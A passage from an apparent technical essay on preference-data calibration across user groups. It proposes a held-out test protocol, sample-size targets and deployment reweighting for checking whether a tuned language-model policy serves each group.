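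*Multicalibration for Modeling Censored Survival Data with Universal Adaptability* (2024) adapts multicalibration to predictions of how long patients survive. But no published study appears to have applied Shifty or universal adaptability to preference comparisons.

The closest calibration methods for preference data do not require accurate predictions for every group under every plausible change of prompts. *PEBS* corrects for differences in how individual raters use a 0–100 scale. Halpern and colleagues proposed ensembles that match how often people disagree, without using group labels. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains language models to predict the share of raters who will prefer each response, but nearly all of its training labels come from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

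### A test protocol

Since no certificate covers all the changes that a language model will meet, a developer has to measure their effects. A random test split can't do this, because it has the same groups, topics and dates as the training data. The developer should hold out whole categories instead:

| Change | Test |
|---|---|
| New groups | Train without one group's comparisons, measure that group's value, and repeat for each group |
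| New prompts | Hold out whole topics, such as medicine or elections, and remove near-copies of the test prompts from training |
| Later use | Train on earlier months and test on later ones |
| Changed preferences | Ask members of each group to judge a fixed set of old response pairs again |
| New responses | Ask each group to rate what the tuned policy writes, at several KL divergences |

No rater should appear in both training and test data, except in a small study that asks the same people twice to measure how consistent they are. Each test should also include at least one policy that the developer rejected, so that the test can reveal an inversion. A final test should combine several changes, as a real launch does.

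The developer could test the starting model and policies tuned to 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times the intended KL divergence from it, measuring the divergence separately on each group's prompts. At each level, members of every group would compare the tuned policy's responses with the starting model's. A group's win rate doesn't require a common scale of satisfaction, but it shows only how often the group prefers the tuned policy's responses, not by how much. Testing several levels would show whether one group's win rate peaks at a lower divergence than the others'.

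**Sample size.** A reasonable target is an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap at the usual 5% significance level. The number of ratings needed depends on the comparison:

| Comparison | Ratings needed per group |
|---|---|
| Reward-model accuracy of 75% in one group and 70% in another | 1,250 |
| Win rates of 52.5% in one group and 47.5% in another | 1,570 |
| The same win rates, with ten ratings per person and a correlation of 0.1 between them | 3,000 |
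| The same win rates, when checking every pair among ten groups | 3,400 |
| One group choosing between two policies, 55% to 45% | 780 |

About 1,600 independent ratings per group is a sensible minimum for comparing two groups. Testing six groups on four policies would take about 38,000 ratings. If a minority makes up 5% of users, a random sample would need more than 31,000 ratings per policy to include enough from that minority, so the developer should recruit from each group separately.

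The test in the last row of the table takes the least effort and gives the most direct evidence of an inversion. If most members of every group prefer the rejected policy on new prompts, the developer chose the wrong policy.

**Deployment traffic.** After launch, the developer should track how each group's mix of topics changes and reweight the ratings already collected for each topic to match. In the example of P and Q, the developer would see that group B is better off with Q as soon as contested prompts pass 25%, without collecting new ratings. This works only while people's preferences and the policy's answers stay the same, so the developer also needs fresh ratings at regular intervals and after every model update.

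Those ratings should come from randomly invited users, because people who press feedback buttons may differ from those who don't. Users who agree to state their group could supply the group labels. Prompts that fit none of the tested topics need their own ratings, because reweighting old ratings can't show how well the policy answers them.
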